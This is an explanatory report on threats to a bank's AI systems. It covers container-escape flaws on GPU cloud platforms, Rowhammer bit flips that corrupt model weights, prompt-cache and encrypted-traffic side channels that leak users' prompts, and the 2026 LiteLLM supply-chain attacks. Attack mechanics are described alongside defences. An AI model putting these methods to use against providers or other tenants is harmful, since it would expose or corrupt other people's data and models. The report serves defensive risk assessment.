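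The estimate for the 2024 flaw was ambiguous too. Wiz put it at "over 35% of cloud environments" in its headline, while SecurityWeek's *Critical Nvidia Security Flaw Exposes Cloud AI Systems to Host Takeover* reported 35% of the environments that use Nvidia GPUs. If 400 of 1,000 environments use such GPUs, 350 are exposed on the first reading and 140 on the second. Either way, the toolkit is common enough for a bank to check whether its own systems and suppliers use it.

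None of these sources reports that criminals have used the toolkit flaws. According to GCVE (2025), a public database of software flaws, the US cybersecurity agency CISA marked exploitation of the July 2025 flaw as "none", but it did so only a day after Wiz published the details. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-24260* (2026), an automated tracker, listed no evidence of attacks or public exploit code for the 2026 flaw on 13 November 2026. Attacks may still have gone unseen, because an intruder who controls the host can alter many of the logs that would reveal the break-in.

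### What researchers reached on real platforms

Wiz's researchers used the 2024 flaw on commercial platforms before the providers could have known about it. Riancho, Ben-Sasson and Shustin (2026) say that all the major AI platforms they tested were susceptible, meaning that the researchers could get out of their own container on each one. They could prove access to other customers' data only in some cases.

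Replicate was one of them. It runs AI models that its customers upload. The slides by Ben-Sasson and Riancho show how the researchers uploaded their own model package, escaped from its container and searched the host's files, where they found the password to a central database. This database held the task queue for the whole service, which carried customers' prompts and the models' answers. With the password, an attacker could have read the prompts and answers of public and private models, and could have interfered with the answers. A bank using such a service could have its data leaked and possibly its output altered, even if every system it could inspect was working properly.

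At DigitalOcean's Paperspace service, the host's files contained a powerful credential for Kubernetes, the software that managed containers across a cluster of more than 700 machines. The credential gave the researchers access to customers' secrets, source code and models without their having to break into the other machines one by one.

The same flaw did much less damage elsewhere. *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (Ben-Sasson and Riancho, 2025) compares attempts on Azure, DigitalOcean and Replicate. One had a minor impact, another led to lateral movement that alerted the provider's defenders, and the third ended in a complete takeover of the service. The slides suggest that the takeover was at DigitalOcean, and a machine-written summary of the talk indicates that the minor impact was at Azure. Ben-Sasson and Ohfeld (2026) attribute the differences to how each provider designed its service.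 The damage a container escape can do depends heavily on which credentials the provider leaves on the machine.

Azure did less well against later attacks. Black Hat's *Lost in Normalization* (2026), the abstract of a conference talk, describes a break-in to the GPU version of Azure Container Instances, a service that runs customers' containers. The researchers obtained the code of an internal component that Microsoft had exposed by mistake, and found two new flaws in it. They could then steal other customers' credentials for private stores of container images. They also gained permission to change images that the service itself used, which might have let an attacker reach every customer at once. Microsoft retired the service shortly after the disclosure. Unit 42's *Finding Azurescape* describes an earlier break-in of this kind to the ordinary version of the service, and calls it the first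 cross-account container takeover in a public cloud.

Shared databases can fail in a similar way, which matters for the loan assistant's document store. In 2026 Wiz disclosed CosmosEscape, a break in the boundary between tenants (customers) of a Microsoft database service. InfoQ (2026) reports that Microsoft blocked the attack in two days but needed six months to redesign the system. Microsoft found no evidence of harm to customers, but neither company said how long the flaw had existed or what period the review of access logs covered. InfoQ suggests that customers of any shared service find out where the provider keeps a credential that works across tenants. A bank could ask its document store's provider about this before signing a contract.

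### Taking turns, partitioning or renting the whole machine

Providers can allocate GPUs to customers in several ways, which differ in what they keep separate. The cheapest is time-slicing, in which programs take turns using the whole GPU, for example for a quarter of a second each. A program's data can stay in the GPU's memory while other programs run. Nvidia's Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) divides one GPU into fixed parts, each with its own section of memory. A provider can also give each customer a whole GPU or a whole computer.

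| Way of sharing | What it separates | What tenants still share | Where a container escape leads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking turns (time-slicing) | Each program's turn and the memory addresses it may use | The GPU's memory chips, and often the host | To every tenant with containers on that host |
| Partitioning in hardware (MIG) | Computing units and sections of memory | The GPU as a whole, and the host if tenants use containers | The same, unless each part belongs to a separate virtual machine |
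| One virtual machine per tenant, with its own GPU | The GPU and the operating system | The host and its virtualisation software | To the tenant's own virtual machine |
| One tenant per machine | The whole computer | The provider's network, storage and management systems | To that tenant's host and any credentials on it |

A bank that asks only how a provider divides the GPU may overlook the toolkit flaws. Two tenants can have separate hardware partitions but still run in containers on the same host, where the toolkit's hook can act on both. Two tenants may also have separate virtual machines but take turns using the same memory chips, in which case an attacker might be able to change the other tenant's data without escaping their own virtual machine.

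### Changing a model through its memory chips

Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025), in *GPUHammer*, made such a change on an Nvidia A6000, a workstation GPU that cloud companies also rent out. They used Rowhammer, a weakness in memory chips that researchers had previously exploited mainly in ordinary computer memory. The chips store each bit as an electrical charge in a tiny cell, and the cells lie in rows. Opening one row repeatedly can make charge leak from nearby rows until a bit changes value. An attacker with access to only one row can therefore alter a neighbouring row that belongs to someone else.

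As a defence, the chip refreshes all its cells many times a second and gives extra refreshes to the neighbours of rows that a program opens suspiciously often. The researchers found that the A6000's memory could track at most 16 such rows in each bank, a block of rows that share circuitry, so they opened up to 24 rows in rotation, most of them decoys.

To flip a bit, the researchers had to open a row at least 12,300 times before the next regular refresh. A simple program managed about 100,000 openings in that time, or roughly 4,200 for each of 24 rows, which was too few to flip a bit. By running many threads in parallel, they got close to 500,000, or about 20,800 per row. They tested four memory banks and found eight bits they could flip.

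To target a model, the attacker first looks for weak cells in their own memory. They release the piece containing those cells just before the victim's program requests memory, and a widely used memory manager assigns that piece directly to the victim. The attacker keeps the rows next to it and starts opening them.

One bit can be enough because of how computers store a model's weights. In the common 16-bit format, a few of the bits form an exponent, which sets the size of the number. Changing the exponent's highest bit from 0 to 1 multiplies the weight by 65,536. A weight of 0.02 becomes about 1,311 and outweighs the other numbers in the calculation.

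The researchers tried this on five image-recognition models. The most damaging flips reduced average accuracy from 71% to about 0.1%. These are the worst results from 50 attempts per model, which took around 30 minutes. The average model was already almost useless after eight attempts. Two of the four flips they tried hit less important bits and had practically no effect. They had no suitable flip for models with 32-bit weights.

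The fraud model is also a neural network, so a similar bit flip could probably make its scores meaningless. But the bank would notice within minutes and could reload the model from a clean file. A thief who wants one merchant's payments to pass would need a much more precise change. GPUHammer is therefore stronger evidence that attackers could cause a new kind of outage than that they could commit fraud unnoticed.

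Nvidia recommends error-correcting code (ECC) as the remedy, which stores extra bits so that the GPU can repair a single flipped bit. On the A6000, ECC takes up about 6.5% of the memory (about 3 of 48 gigabytes), and it slowed machine-learning programs by 3% to 10%. Operators often leave it off for these reasons, and the GPUHammer attack relies on this. A 10% delay would hardly matter for a fraud model that answers in a few milliseconds.

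ECC is a weaker remedy than it first seemed. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) opened the important rows far more often than the decoys, which earlier attacks on GPUs had not done. It produced more than 114,000 flips per gigabyte on the A6000, compared with 16 for GPUHammer. With so many flips, two or three sometimes fall into the same small block of data. ECC can detect two flips in a block but not repair them, and it may miss three.

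When the A6000 detects an error it can't repair, every program on it stops and someone has to reset it. With ECC on, Lin and colleagues caused about one such crash an hour. Assuming each recovery takes 18 minutes, they calculate that an attacker could keep the machine out of service 22.7% of the time, or about five and a half hours a day. If the invented bank from the earlier example let payments through unscreened during those hours, it would lose roughly an extra $32,000 a day to fraud.

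GPUThor also used the bit flips to take control of the whole computer. Tables in the GPU's memory determine which addresses each program may use, and by corrupting an entry the attacker could reach the computer's main memory as well. Three other attacks from 2026, GDDRHammer, GeForge and GPUBreach, had already done this without ECC. With ECC on, GPUThor needed about four days to find suitable memory cells and then less than two minutes to break in. The attack was carried out on a machine with a single tenant, so it also threatens a bank that rents a whole machine, because an intruder in one poorly protected container could use it to take over the rest of the machine.

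GPUThor worked only on Nvidia workstation GPUs with one type of memory. It caused no flips on the newer models tested, or on GPUs with high-bandwidth memory, the type used in data-centre chips such as the A100 and H100. Providers of large language models mostly use data-centre chips, so the attack probably cannot reach the loan assistant for now. The fraud model could well run on a cheaper workstation GPU, and a bank that rents one may not be able to turn on ECC. The researchers rented three of their four GPUs from a cloud provider that did not offer that option.

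The toolkit flaws would still be far easier for an attacker to use today. They worked on any type of Nvidia GPU, required one prepared image instead of days of searching, and gave access to readable data.

### Confidential computing

Both kinds of attack can give an intruder the powers of the host's administrator. Confidential computing is a set of processor features meant to keep a tenant's data secret even from that administrator. The processor encrypts a virtual machine's memory with a key that the host's software can't read. It also supplies an attestation, which is a signed proof of what is running.

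Suppose the example bank moves its fraud model to such a machine. As the machine starts, the processor computes a fingerprint of the software it has loaded and signs it with a key built into the chip. If the signature is valid and the fingerprint matches the one the bank expects, the bank sends the key that unlocks the model's weights and the customer history. If an intruder on the host had added a program that copies payments, the fingerprint would be different and the bank would not send the key.

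Nvidia's version gives one or more whole GPUs to a single confidential virtual machine. Lin and colleagues expect this to prevent one tenant from tampering with another's data in the way GPUHammer did, because tenants don't share a memory bank. They expect the same of MIG, which gives tenants separate memory channels, but they tested neither. An intruder who escaped from another tenant's container onto the host would find the data in a bank's confidential virtual machine encrypted.

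The data is readable inside the confidential machine because the model has to work with it. A flaw in the bank's own inference server or a stolen database password is therefore as dangerous as before. The signed proof shows which software is running, but that software may well contain an unpatched toolkit. The host's administrator can still switch the machine off. Observers may also learn something from the timing and size of messages, and *GPUThor* cites earlier work in which the connection between the main processor and the GPU leaked data despite these protections.

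Someone who can open the computer's case is harder to stop than a remote tenant. Main memory usually sits in sockets on the circuit board, and an attacker could put a recording device between a memory module and the processor. The device would record only encrypted data, but if the same value at the same address always encrypts to the same result, the attacker can see when values repeat and might eventually work out a secret from the pattern. The worst secret to lose would be the key that signs the proofs. With it, an attacker could produce a valid proof for a machine that has no protection, and the bank would send its data there. A bank that uses confidential computing therefore still has to rely on the provider's locks and staff checks.

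### Are containers enough?

Wiz argues that containers "are not a strong security barrier", and that a service with several tenants needs at least one stronger barrier, such as virtual machines. Wiz profits from concern about cloud security, but four escape flaws in one component within two years support its view. Even gVisor, which puts an extra layer between a container and the host's kernel, did not fully stop the first of these flaws from being exploited. Wiz could still attach the host's files to a gVisor container, although the last step to full control needed changes on some systems.

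If each tenant has its own virtual machine, the toolkit runs inside that machine. An attacker who escapes from a container there gains control only of their own virtual machine, and would need a second flaw, in the virtualisation software, to reach another tenant. Such flaws exist, and a virtual machine is little help if the provider leaves a credential for all its customers within the attacker's reach, so Wiz's advice is only a minimum.

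The argument for separate virtual machines is weaker when all the containers belong to one firm. The fraud model's virtual machine holds several containers, all of them the bank's own. Giving each container its own virtual machine would limit the damage if one contained hidden malicious code, but narrower credentials would provide part of that benefit at almost no cost.

The cost of stronger isolation depends mainly on how busy the GPU is. A virtual machine needs some memory for its own operating system and takes longer to start than a container, which matters to platforms that start a model only when a request arrives. Once it is running with its own GPU, the loss of speed is usually small, because the GPU does the same arithmetic as before. The larger expense is idle hardware. Suppose a GPU costs $3 an hour, or $26,280 a year, and the bank's fraud model keeps it busy a quarter of the time.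 If four tenants could share it perfectly, each would pay $6,570, so having it alone costs the bank another $19,710 a year. For a model that keeps its GPU busy all day, the extra cost is close to zero because there is little idle time to share.

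## What do timing and encrypted traffic give away?

A provider that gives every customer a separate virtual machine can still leak what those customers are working on. An attacker can send ordinary requests from their own account and time the responses, or watch encrypted traffic without contacting the service at all. Neither of these side channels requires a break-in, and both usually reveal much less than a copy of the text would.

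### Answers that come back too fast

Before a model produces the first token of an answer, it computes intermediate results for each token in the prompt. These results depend only on that token and the ones before it, so if two prompts begin with the same 3,000 tokens, the results for those tokens are identical. A service can store the results and reuse them instead of computing them again, which is called prompt caching. This shortens the wait for the first token and lowers the price. OpenAI charges 90% less for the stored part of a prompt on its GPT-5 models, according to *CacheProbe* (Fahey, 2026).

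If all customers share one cache, a fast answer suggests that someone else recently sent a prompt with the same beginning. In *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (2025), Gu, Li and colleagues tested 17 commercial providers for this in September and October 2024. One account, acting as the victim, sent a prompt of 5,000 random letters. A second account then sent a prompt with the same first 95%, and the researchers timed the reply. For comparison, they timed replies to new random prompts, which no cache could contain. They took 250 timings of each kind and counted a provider as caching only if chance would produce so large a difference between the two sets less than once in 100 million tests.

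The researchers ran the test within one account, then between colleagues in one organisation, then between unrelated customers. Eight of the 17 providers cached prompts, and seven shared the cache between unrelated customers. OpenAI and Microsoft's Azure were among the seven, but only for a model that turns text into numbers for searching, the kind a bank's document store might use. OpenAI and Anthropic shared their chat models' cached prompts only within a customer's organisation, as both had documented. After the researchers reported their results, at least five providers made changes, such as ending the sharing between organisations or updating their documentation.

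The audit shows that an attacker can confirm a guess. Reading an unknown prompt is much harder, because the attacker has to find each next token by trying candidates, and one mistake makes everything after it wrong. Gu and colleagues could not do it in practice because they couldn't reliably detect the tiny amount of time saved by one extra cached token. Each attempt also stored their own guess in the cache, which made repeat measurements unreliable.

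Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *I Know What You Asked*, avoided the timing problem with an attack called PromptPeek. Some inference servers first answer the waiting request whose beginning matches the most stored text, instead of answering requests in order of arrival. The attacker uses a language model to suggest likely next tokens, sends each as a request among filler requests, and checks which one the server answers out of turn. The token in that request is correct, and the attacker then repeats the process for the next token.

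When the attacker knew a prompt's template and wanted only the details a user had filled in, PromptPeek recovered some or all of them in 99% of cases. One template asked the model to act as a financial adviser, and the attack recovered the user's monthly income of $4,000 and regular expenses such as $1,200 for housing. With no prior knowledge, the rate was 95%, again including partial recoveries. On the most irregular set of prompts, the attack recovered only 56 of 180 completely. The average number of guesses per prompt ranged from about 950 to 4,850, not counting the filler.

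The researchers ran these experiments on a single GPU of their own. In a public cloud, the attacker's requests may go to a different GPU from the victim's, and the researchers did not work out how to overcome this. The attack also recovered less of the target text once more than 200 simulated users were active, because those users' requests pushed the text out of memory.

### Gateways that undo the separation

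By late 2025, the large providers had mostly stopped the leak between direct customers, but gateways had reintroduced it. Fahey found no cache sharing between accounts that connected directly to OpenAI, Groq or Fireworks, but found it at all three when he ran the same tests through OpenRouter. OpenRouter passes its customers' requests to many model providers and uses its own account with each, so the provider treats all of OpenRouter's customers as one organisation. The second account hit the first one's cached text in every test with Groq, but in only 4.8% of tests with OpenAI. The sharing stopped when customers supplied their own provider keys.

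*KeyPooling* (Sun, Cai and colleagues, 2026) found the same problem in software that firms can run themselves. It tested five open-source gateways, including LiteLLM, and none gave each customer a separate provider credential by default. When customers shared a credential, one could detect another's cached text through any of the five. The attacker didn't need to measure response times, because the providers report how many tokens of each request came from the cache.

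Sun and colleagues also recovered eight words through a live commercial gateway, using 258 requests including the controls. They had planted the words themselves and had only four candidates for each. They calculate that the same procedure would take about 98,000 requests with 2,048 candidates per word. An attacker is therefore more likely to test for a known document than to read an unknown one.

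The example bank's gateway could cause this leak inside the bank. Suppose the merger team and the trading floor both use the gateway, which holds one key for the provider. Banks are supposed to keep such teams from learning each other's business. A trader with direct access to the gateway suspects that the bank is advising on a bid for a certain manufacturer. He sends the bank's standard instructions followed by the manufacturer's annual report, and the usage record shows that 30,000 tokens came from the cache, so he learns that somebody at the bank has recently put that report through the model.

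The result doesn't identify who sent the report or why, and a credit analyst could have sent it for an innocent reason. The trader must also match the text exactly from the first token. An outsider on a shared commercial gateway would learn even less from a public document, because any of the gateway's customers might have sent it. A hit on a confidential document would reveal much more, but only someone who already has the document can test for it.

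### What separate caches cost

Gu and colleagues recommend a separate cache for each user. They expect this to keep most of the benefit of caching, because different users seldom send prompts with long identical beginnings. In *CacheSolidarity*, Pennas, Papaioannou and colleagues (2026) consider full separation inefficient. Their system lets users share a cache until the pattern of reuse looks suspicious, then stops sharing only the text concerned. It achieved up to 70% more reuse and up to 30% faster responses than separate caches.

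How often each group repeats its own prompts explains much of the disagreement. Suppose four teams send prompts of 10,000 tokens, the first 9,000 of which are the same instructions, and cached tokens cost a tenth of the normal price. If each team sends 100 requests while the cache lasts, separate caches raise input costs by about 3%, because each team pays full price for the instructions only once. If each team sends five, the increase is 53%. A gateway can reduce the increase by sharing the cache for the public instructions and separating only what follows. Sun and colleagues modelled this on recorded requests and found that it raised costs by 1.7% to 2.5%.

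A bank can also get separate caches by opening separate accounts. OpenAI separates caches by organisation. Anthropic's own service separates them by workspace, and one organisation can have up to 100 workspaces. Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud separate caches for Anthropic's models only by organisation.

Other defences disguise the timing. *Mirage* (2026) describes a system that keeps the shared cache but alters the timing of answers once someone appears to be probing it. This would help little if the service also reports the number of cached tokens. Pennas and colleagues found that waiting times on a busy server also help hide the difference between cached and uncached prompts, while large models and long shared beginnings make it easier to see.

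### The shape of an encrypted answer

The second leak arises because chat services usually stream their answers, sending each token or small group of tokens as soon as the model produces it. Encryption adds a fixed amount to the length of each message, so someone watching the connection can record how the sizes vary, along with the pauses between messages. Answers about merger law and holiday leave tend to differ in word lengths and overall length. *Remote Timing Attacks on Efficient Language Model Inference* (2024) used the pauses alone to predict the topic of a conversation.

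*Whisper Leak* (McDonald and Bar Or, 2025) tested the method on 28 commercial models. The two Microsoft researchers chose the legality of money laundering as their sensitive topic. They wrote 100 versions of a question about it, sent each version 100 times, and mixed these with 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora. They used the sizes and timings to train three kinds of classifier, one based on decision trees and two on neural networks, and tested them on versions of the question left out of training.

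Each classifier's score combines the share of its alarms that were correct with the share of targets it found. A perfect score is 100%, and guessing would score about 50%. For 17 of the 28 models, the best classifier scored above 97%. The best scores were lower for Google's Gemini models (82% to 84%) and Amazon's Nova models (71% to 78%), which means their traffic revealed less about the topic. Message sizes were usually more revealing than timings.

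These scores come from data in which almost half the conversations concerned money laundering. Sensitive topics are rare in real traffic, so more of the alarms would be false. Suppose an attacker records 10,001 conversations, one of which is about a secret merger, and uses a detector that catches 95% of targets and wrongly flags 1% of everything else. The detector would raise about 100 false alarms, and any given alarm would have less than a 1% chance of being correct.

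| Share of ordinary conversations wrongly flagged | False alarms for each true one | Chance that an alarm is right |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 105 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 10.5 | 9% |
| 0.01% | 1.05 | 49% |
| 0.001% | 0.105 | 90% |

For half of its flags to be correct, the attacker's detector can wrongly flag only about one in 10,500 ordinary conversations. The limit falls to about one in 95,000 if nine in ten flags are to be correct.

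McDonald and Bar Or estimated how well their classifiers would work with 10,000 unrelated questions for every target. For 17 models, they report that an attacker could set the detector strictly enough to raise no false alarms and still catch 5% to 20% of the targets. They acknowledge that they extrapolated this from a smaller test. Their figures are consistent with a test on about 2,340 unrelated questions, a fifth of those they collected. For a detector that catches half the targets, a single false alarm in a test of that size would lower the estimated share of correct alarms from 100% to 10.5%, the 
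figure they report for four of the models.

The test produced no false alarms in 2,340 attempts, but the false-alarm rate could still be as high as one in 780. At that rate, a detector that catches 20% of targets would raise about 64 false alarms for each correct one. The actual rate may be far lower, but the test was too small to show it.

An attacker can get a higher share of correct flags by choosing which connection to watch. If one in 20 conversations on the merger team's connection concerns the deal, the detector that wrongly flags 1% will be right about 83% of the conversations it flags.

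### What a watcher could learn about a bank

An attacker looking for a particular merger has to choose the topic in advance, write many questions about it, record how the bank's model answers them, and train a detector. Nearly all of a merger team's conversations are about mergers, so the detector would have to tell one deal from another, perhaps by little more than a company's name. McDonald and Bar Or separated one topic from a broad mixture of everyday questions, but they didn't test distinctions that fine. An attacker who already suspects a deal might get some confirmation, for example from a sudden rise in questions about takeover rules.

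Newer results cover more kinds of information but have a similar limit. Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, recorded 60,000 exchanges with ten models. They could identify the model from the encrypted traffic with 97.7% accuracy, and which of six kinds of request the user had made with 76.7% accuracy (guessing would give about 17%). They could also identify which of ten tasks, including contract analysis, a team of AI agents was doing, with up to 90.7% accuracy. Knowing which model a bank uses could help an attacker choose a supplier to target next. But the researchers ran the models on their own server, tested only categories the classifier had been trained on, and assumed that the attacker could tell where each conversation began and ended.

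The attacker must also be able to see the traffic between the user and the service. A telecoms company can see it, and so can a government that can compel the company's help, someone on the same Wi-Fi, or an intruder who controls a router. The loan assistant's gateway makes spying harder for an outsider, because requests from the whole bank leave from one place and the outsider must first separate them. An employee who uses a chatbot over hotel Wi-Fi doesn't have this protection.

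### Hiding the sizes and pauses

McDonald and Bar Or reported the Whisper Leak attack to the providers in June 2025. OpenAI, xAI, Mistral and Microsoft had deployed fixes by October, while some others declined or never replied. All the Whisper Leak results for commercial models predate those fixes. The table shows how well the defences worked on GPT-4o mini, which was unusually hard to protect.

| Defence | Classifier's score before and after | Cost |
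|---|---|---|
| Padding each message with text of random length | 97.5% to 92.9% | Somewhat larger messages |
| Sending tokens in groups of five | 98.2% to 94.8% | The answer appears in bursts |
| Adding dummy messages | 98.1% to 93.3% | Two to three times the traffic |

Even improvements that look small can matter, because a small rise in false alarms can make a detector useless when the topic is rare. McDonald and Bar Or judge that padding probably removes the practical risk from current attack techniques. Grouping tokens worked much better on most other models they tried, though some services that already sent four or more tokens at a time still leaked information.

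A bank that doesn't want to rely on its provider for protection can turn off streaming for sensitive work, so the whole answer arrives at once. At 50 tokens a second, the user then waits ten seconds for a 500-token answer instead of starting to read almost immediately. Someone watching the traffic can still see the total length and total time, but these reveal less than the full sequence of packet sizes and times.

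### Beside a stolen password

A thief with a password for the example bank's gateway logs can read every question, loan passage and answer in full. With a cache test or a traffic detector, the thief could estimate how likely it is that somebody discussed a topic or used a document, but only after considerable preparation. Stolen credentials are therefore much more dangerous, and a bank that still leaves provider keys in its code should fix that first. None of these studies reports a criminal using either leak, though someone who only watches traffic leaves nothing in the bank's logs.

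The most likely users of these attacks are people who would find a hint valuable, such as a state agency with access to a telecoms network or an employee who wants to trade on a deal. The fraud model reveals almost nothing to them because it returns a single short score. The merger team is the best target in the bank, but it is easy to protect. A separate provider account blocks attacks through the cache, and turning off streaming adds only a few seconds to the team's wait for each answer.

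## How does tampered software get into an AI system?

Attackers can also reach a bank through the software it downloads. Twice in 2026, attackers put malicious code into LiteLLM, a widely used open-source AI gateway, and the machines that installed it ran the code.

### Borrowed code and the machines that assemble it

Developers of a system like the loan assistant download most of their packages from public repositories such as PyPI, the Python Package Index. The installer also fetches any other packages those need. Several popular tools for building AI agents depend on LiteLLM, so developers can install it without having heard of it. Trend Micro's *Your AI Gateway Was a Backdoor* reports 3.4 million LiteLLM downloads a day, though automated systems probably account for most of them.

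These automated systems are called build pipelines. When a developer changes the code, the pipeline starts a temporary machine, downloads every component, tests the result, packages it and publishes it. Nobody types in passwords along the way, so the pipeline needs its own credentials for every step. According to Boost Security's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM*, one security-testing job in LiteLLM's pipeline had access to more than 230 secrets, including the password for publishing on PyPI, database addresses, and keys for every model provider that LiteLLM works with. A malicious program running in that job could have copied them all.

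### From a security scanner to an AI gateway

The March attack began with Trivy, Aqua Security's open-source program that scans software for known flaws. Thousands of projects run Trivy in their pipelines, where it needs to read almost everything. In late February 2026, an intruder exploited a badly configured step in Trivy's own pipeline and stole a token. Aqua disclosed the theft on 1 March and replaced its credentials, but not all at once, and the intruder may have seen some of the new ones.

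On 19 March, a criminal group called TeamPCP used credentials that still worked to publish a malicious version of Trivy. It also redirected nearly all the version labels of the Trivy add-on for GitHub, the site where many projects keep their code and run their pipelines. Pipelines set to use an old, trusted version by its label then received the attackers' code. According to Trend Micro, this code copied credentials from the pipeline's memory and files, while the scan still ran and produced its usual report.

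LiteLLM's pipeline installed Trivy without specifying a version, so it got the newest one. JFrog's *Popular litellm Python package is the latest victim* concludes that the pipeline downloaded the malicious version this way. The official Python advisory, which Openwall (2026) reproduces, also traces the exposed publishing token to Trivy, and LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) identifies Trivy as the likely origin of the compromise.

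Exactly how the attackers got the token is less certain. Boost Security checked the pipeline's logs from 19 to 24 March and found the clean version of Trivy in every run it sampled. The attackers had distributed the malicious version through other download channels, so it may have run on a developer's laptop or in a job that Boost didn't sample. Boost's working hypothesis is still that they got the token through Trivy. The two pieces of malware packed stolen data into archives with the same name, which is good evidence that one group was behind both attacks but doesn't establish how it got the token.

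At 10:39 UTC on 24 March, the attackers uploaded LiteLLM version 1.82.7 to PyPI, bypassing the project's pipeline. Its malicious code ran only when a program loaded the gateway. Thirteen minutes later they uploaded version 1.82.8, which added a start-up file. Python reads such files every time it starts, a documented feature that some legitimate tools rely on. The malware therefore ran with every Python program in the same environment, including programs that did not use LiteLLM.

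Suppose a developer at the example bank installed an agent-building tool at 11:00 UTC that day, and the tool required LiteLLM without specifying a version. She would have received version 1.82.8. The next time she started any Python program, the malware would have searched her machine for more than 50 kinds of secret, including cloud passwords, database passwords and model-provider keys. It would have encrypted the secrets and sent them to an address that looked like one of LiteLLM's own. It would then have installed a backdoor that checked another server every 50 minutes for new programs to run. On a machine in a Kubernetes cluster, it would also have tried to install the backdoor on every other machine in the cluster.

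A programming mistake in the malware led to its discovery. The malware started a new Python process, which triggered the start-up file again, and this repeated until the machine ran out of memory. A researcher at the company FutureSearch noticed this while testing a plug-in that had installed LiteLLM. The attackers also controlled the GitHub account of one of LiteLLM's founders and used it to close the public warning 61 minutes after it appeared. Boost found that 293 of the 334 comments under the warning were generic filler such as "Thanks, that helped!", posted from accounts that the attackers had probably hijacked.

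### Why a gateway was worth attacking

A gateway holds provider keys and can often reach cloud and database credentials too. Researchers disagree about whether TeamPCP chose LiteLLM for this reason. Trend Micro says the campaign did not specifically target AI systems. ITPro's *LiteLLM PyPI compromise* quotes Kiran Raj of the security company Endor Labs, who calls the pattern deliberate because security scanners and gateways both run where credentials are plentiful. Both views could be right if the group wanted credentials of any kind.

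Publishing tokens were especially useful because each one let the attackers reach more victims. TeamPCP used stolen tokens to spread a self-copying program through npm, JavaScript's equivalent of PyPI. The program infected 28 packages from one publisher in under a minute, according to Trend Micro.

### Forty minutes or three hours

Accounts of how long the false LiteLLM releases were available differ by more than two hours. LiteLLM says PyPI quarantined them, which blocks installation, after about 40 minutes. HackerNoon's *I Spent 48 Hours Responding to the LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* puts the quarantine at around 11:25 UTC, 46 minutes after the first upload. In an alert, NHS Digital (2026) gives an end time of 13:38 UTC, which is 2 hours 59 minutes after the first upload. Trend Micro also says the releases were available for about three hours.

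Both figures are given as the time until quarantine, so they can't both be right, and none of these accounts explains the difference. A bank checking its own records doesn't need to resolve this, because LiteLLM advises anyone who installed or upgraded the package between 10:39 and 16:00 UTC to check their systems. The project and PyPI had finished deleting the files by 16:00, according to Dholakia and Jaff (2026), in *Security Townhall Updates*.

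### How many organisations, and exposed to what

Even three hours seems short for malware to reach 2,500 organisations, so most of them probably lost their secrets through Trivy. In August 2026, the threat intelligence companies CloudSEK and Hudson Rock each analysed a collection of about 434,000 files that the attackers had apparently stolen. SOCRadar (2026), another security company, found that 95% of the affected organisations were already in the data before the false LiteLLM releases appeared. Of 2,500 organisations, that leaves about 125 whose first stolen file dates from 24 March or later. Some of the others may also have installed LiteLLM, so the false releases may have affected more than 125.

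The counts of possibly exposed organizations are closer than they look. The headline of The Hacker News' *Malicious LiteLLM Releases Tied to Trivy Hack May Have Exposed 2,100+ Organizations* (2026) gives the lower figure, but the article's text gives CloudSEK's count as more than 2,500. The lower figure may be an earlier or stricter count of the same data. Hudson Rock counted 2,488 company domains, according to InfoStealers' *Largest AI Supply Chain Breach of 2026* (2026). Hudson Rock matched 118,829 records of pipeline runs to those domains, an average of about 48 each. Willing's *Supply Chain Attack Exposes 2,500+ Companies in Largest AI Infrastructure Breach* (2026) reports 434,000 affected pipelines, but that figure seems to be a count of files.

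Attackers probably copied secrets from each organisation in this data, but they may never have used them. Some pipeline credentials expire within minutes, and some owners will have cancelled theirs in time. Hudson Rock told Cyber Security News that its data didn't prove a completed intrusion at every organisation named. Matching files to owners is also difficult. One record contained a SiriusXM email address but came from the servers of AdsWizz, a SiriusXM subsidiary. Many other files contained working passwords but nothing to identify their owner, so the number of exposed organisations could be higher than either count.

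Hudson Rock's list of notable organisations includes Amazon Web Services, Samsung, Cisco, Deloitte and S&P Global. It doesn't include a bank, though CyberInsider's *LiteLLM breach data shows supply chain attack impacted 2488 firms* (2026) says major financial firms were among the exposed domains. Of the listed organisations, S&P Global matters most to banks, many of which buy its credit ratings and market data. InfoStealers reports that a ransomware group called Vect claims to have taken 250 gigabytes from S&P Global, including internal projects and working keys. Ransomware gangs have a reason to exaggerate, so the claim alone doesn't confirm the theft.

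The evidence is stronger for Mercor, a company that recruits experts to help train AI models. OffSeq's *TeamPCP Supply Chain Campaign Update 005* (2026), a machine-written summary, calls Mercor the campaign's first confirmed victim and says the company disclosed losing about four terabytes of data, including source code and identity documents. The attackers also exposed LiteLLM's own customers by making 70 of LiteLLM's private code repositories public. Boost's list includes the production set-ups of several customers, one of which appears from its label to be a payments company.

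### What October did to the new defences

After March, LiteLLM rebuilt its release process. IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM* lists the changes, which included signing container images and letting only one account, tied to a particular office laptop, publish releases. The project also adopted trusted publishing, in which PyPI gives an approved pipeline a credential that lasts only minutes, so there is no permanent publishing password to steal.

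Attackers got past all these safeguards on 21 October 2026. The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM* (2026) summarises the project's own analysis. In May, someone had put a file containing the master key for an experimental LiteLLM service in a public repository. The team noticed and marked the key for cancellation but never cancelled it. On 10 October, an attacker used the key to enter the service and found a GitHub token belonging to the organisation's owner. The attacker then obtained two engineers' tokens and used one to start a release and the other to approve it. The team had relaxed the laptop rule that week so that two engineers could send customers bug fixes every day.

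The attacker had pointed the pipeline at a copy of the project whose name differed from the real one by a hyphen. LiteLLM (2026) acknowledges that its own pipeline then built, signed and published the malicious version 1.107.0. PyPI quarantined it less than two hours later, after about 49,000 downloads. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026) reports that the attacker was testing stolen cloud keys within about four and a half hours. This malware also looked for the provider keys in the gateway's database.

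The two attacks are a useful test of the usual defences, because a defence that would have worked against the March attack may have failed against the October one.

| Defence | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixing every version and checking its hash | Protects firms that had fixed an earlier version | Protects them again; containers that followed the "latest" label received the malware |
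| Short-lived publishing tokens | Leaves no publishing password to steal | Fails, because the attacker ran the approved pipeline |
| Few secrets in the pipeline | Doesn't stop the malware, but leaves it less to steal | The same |
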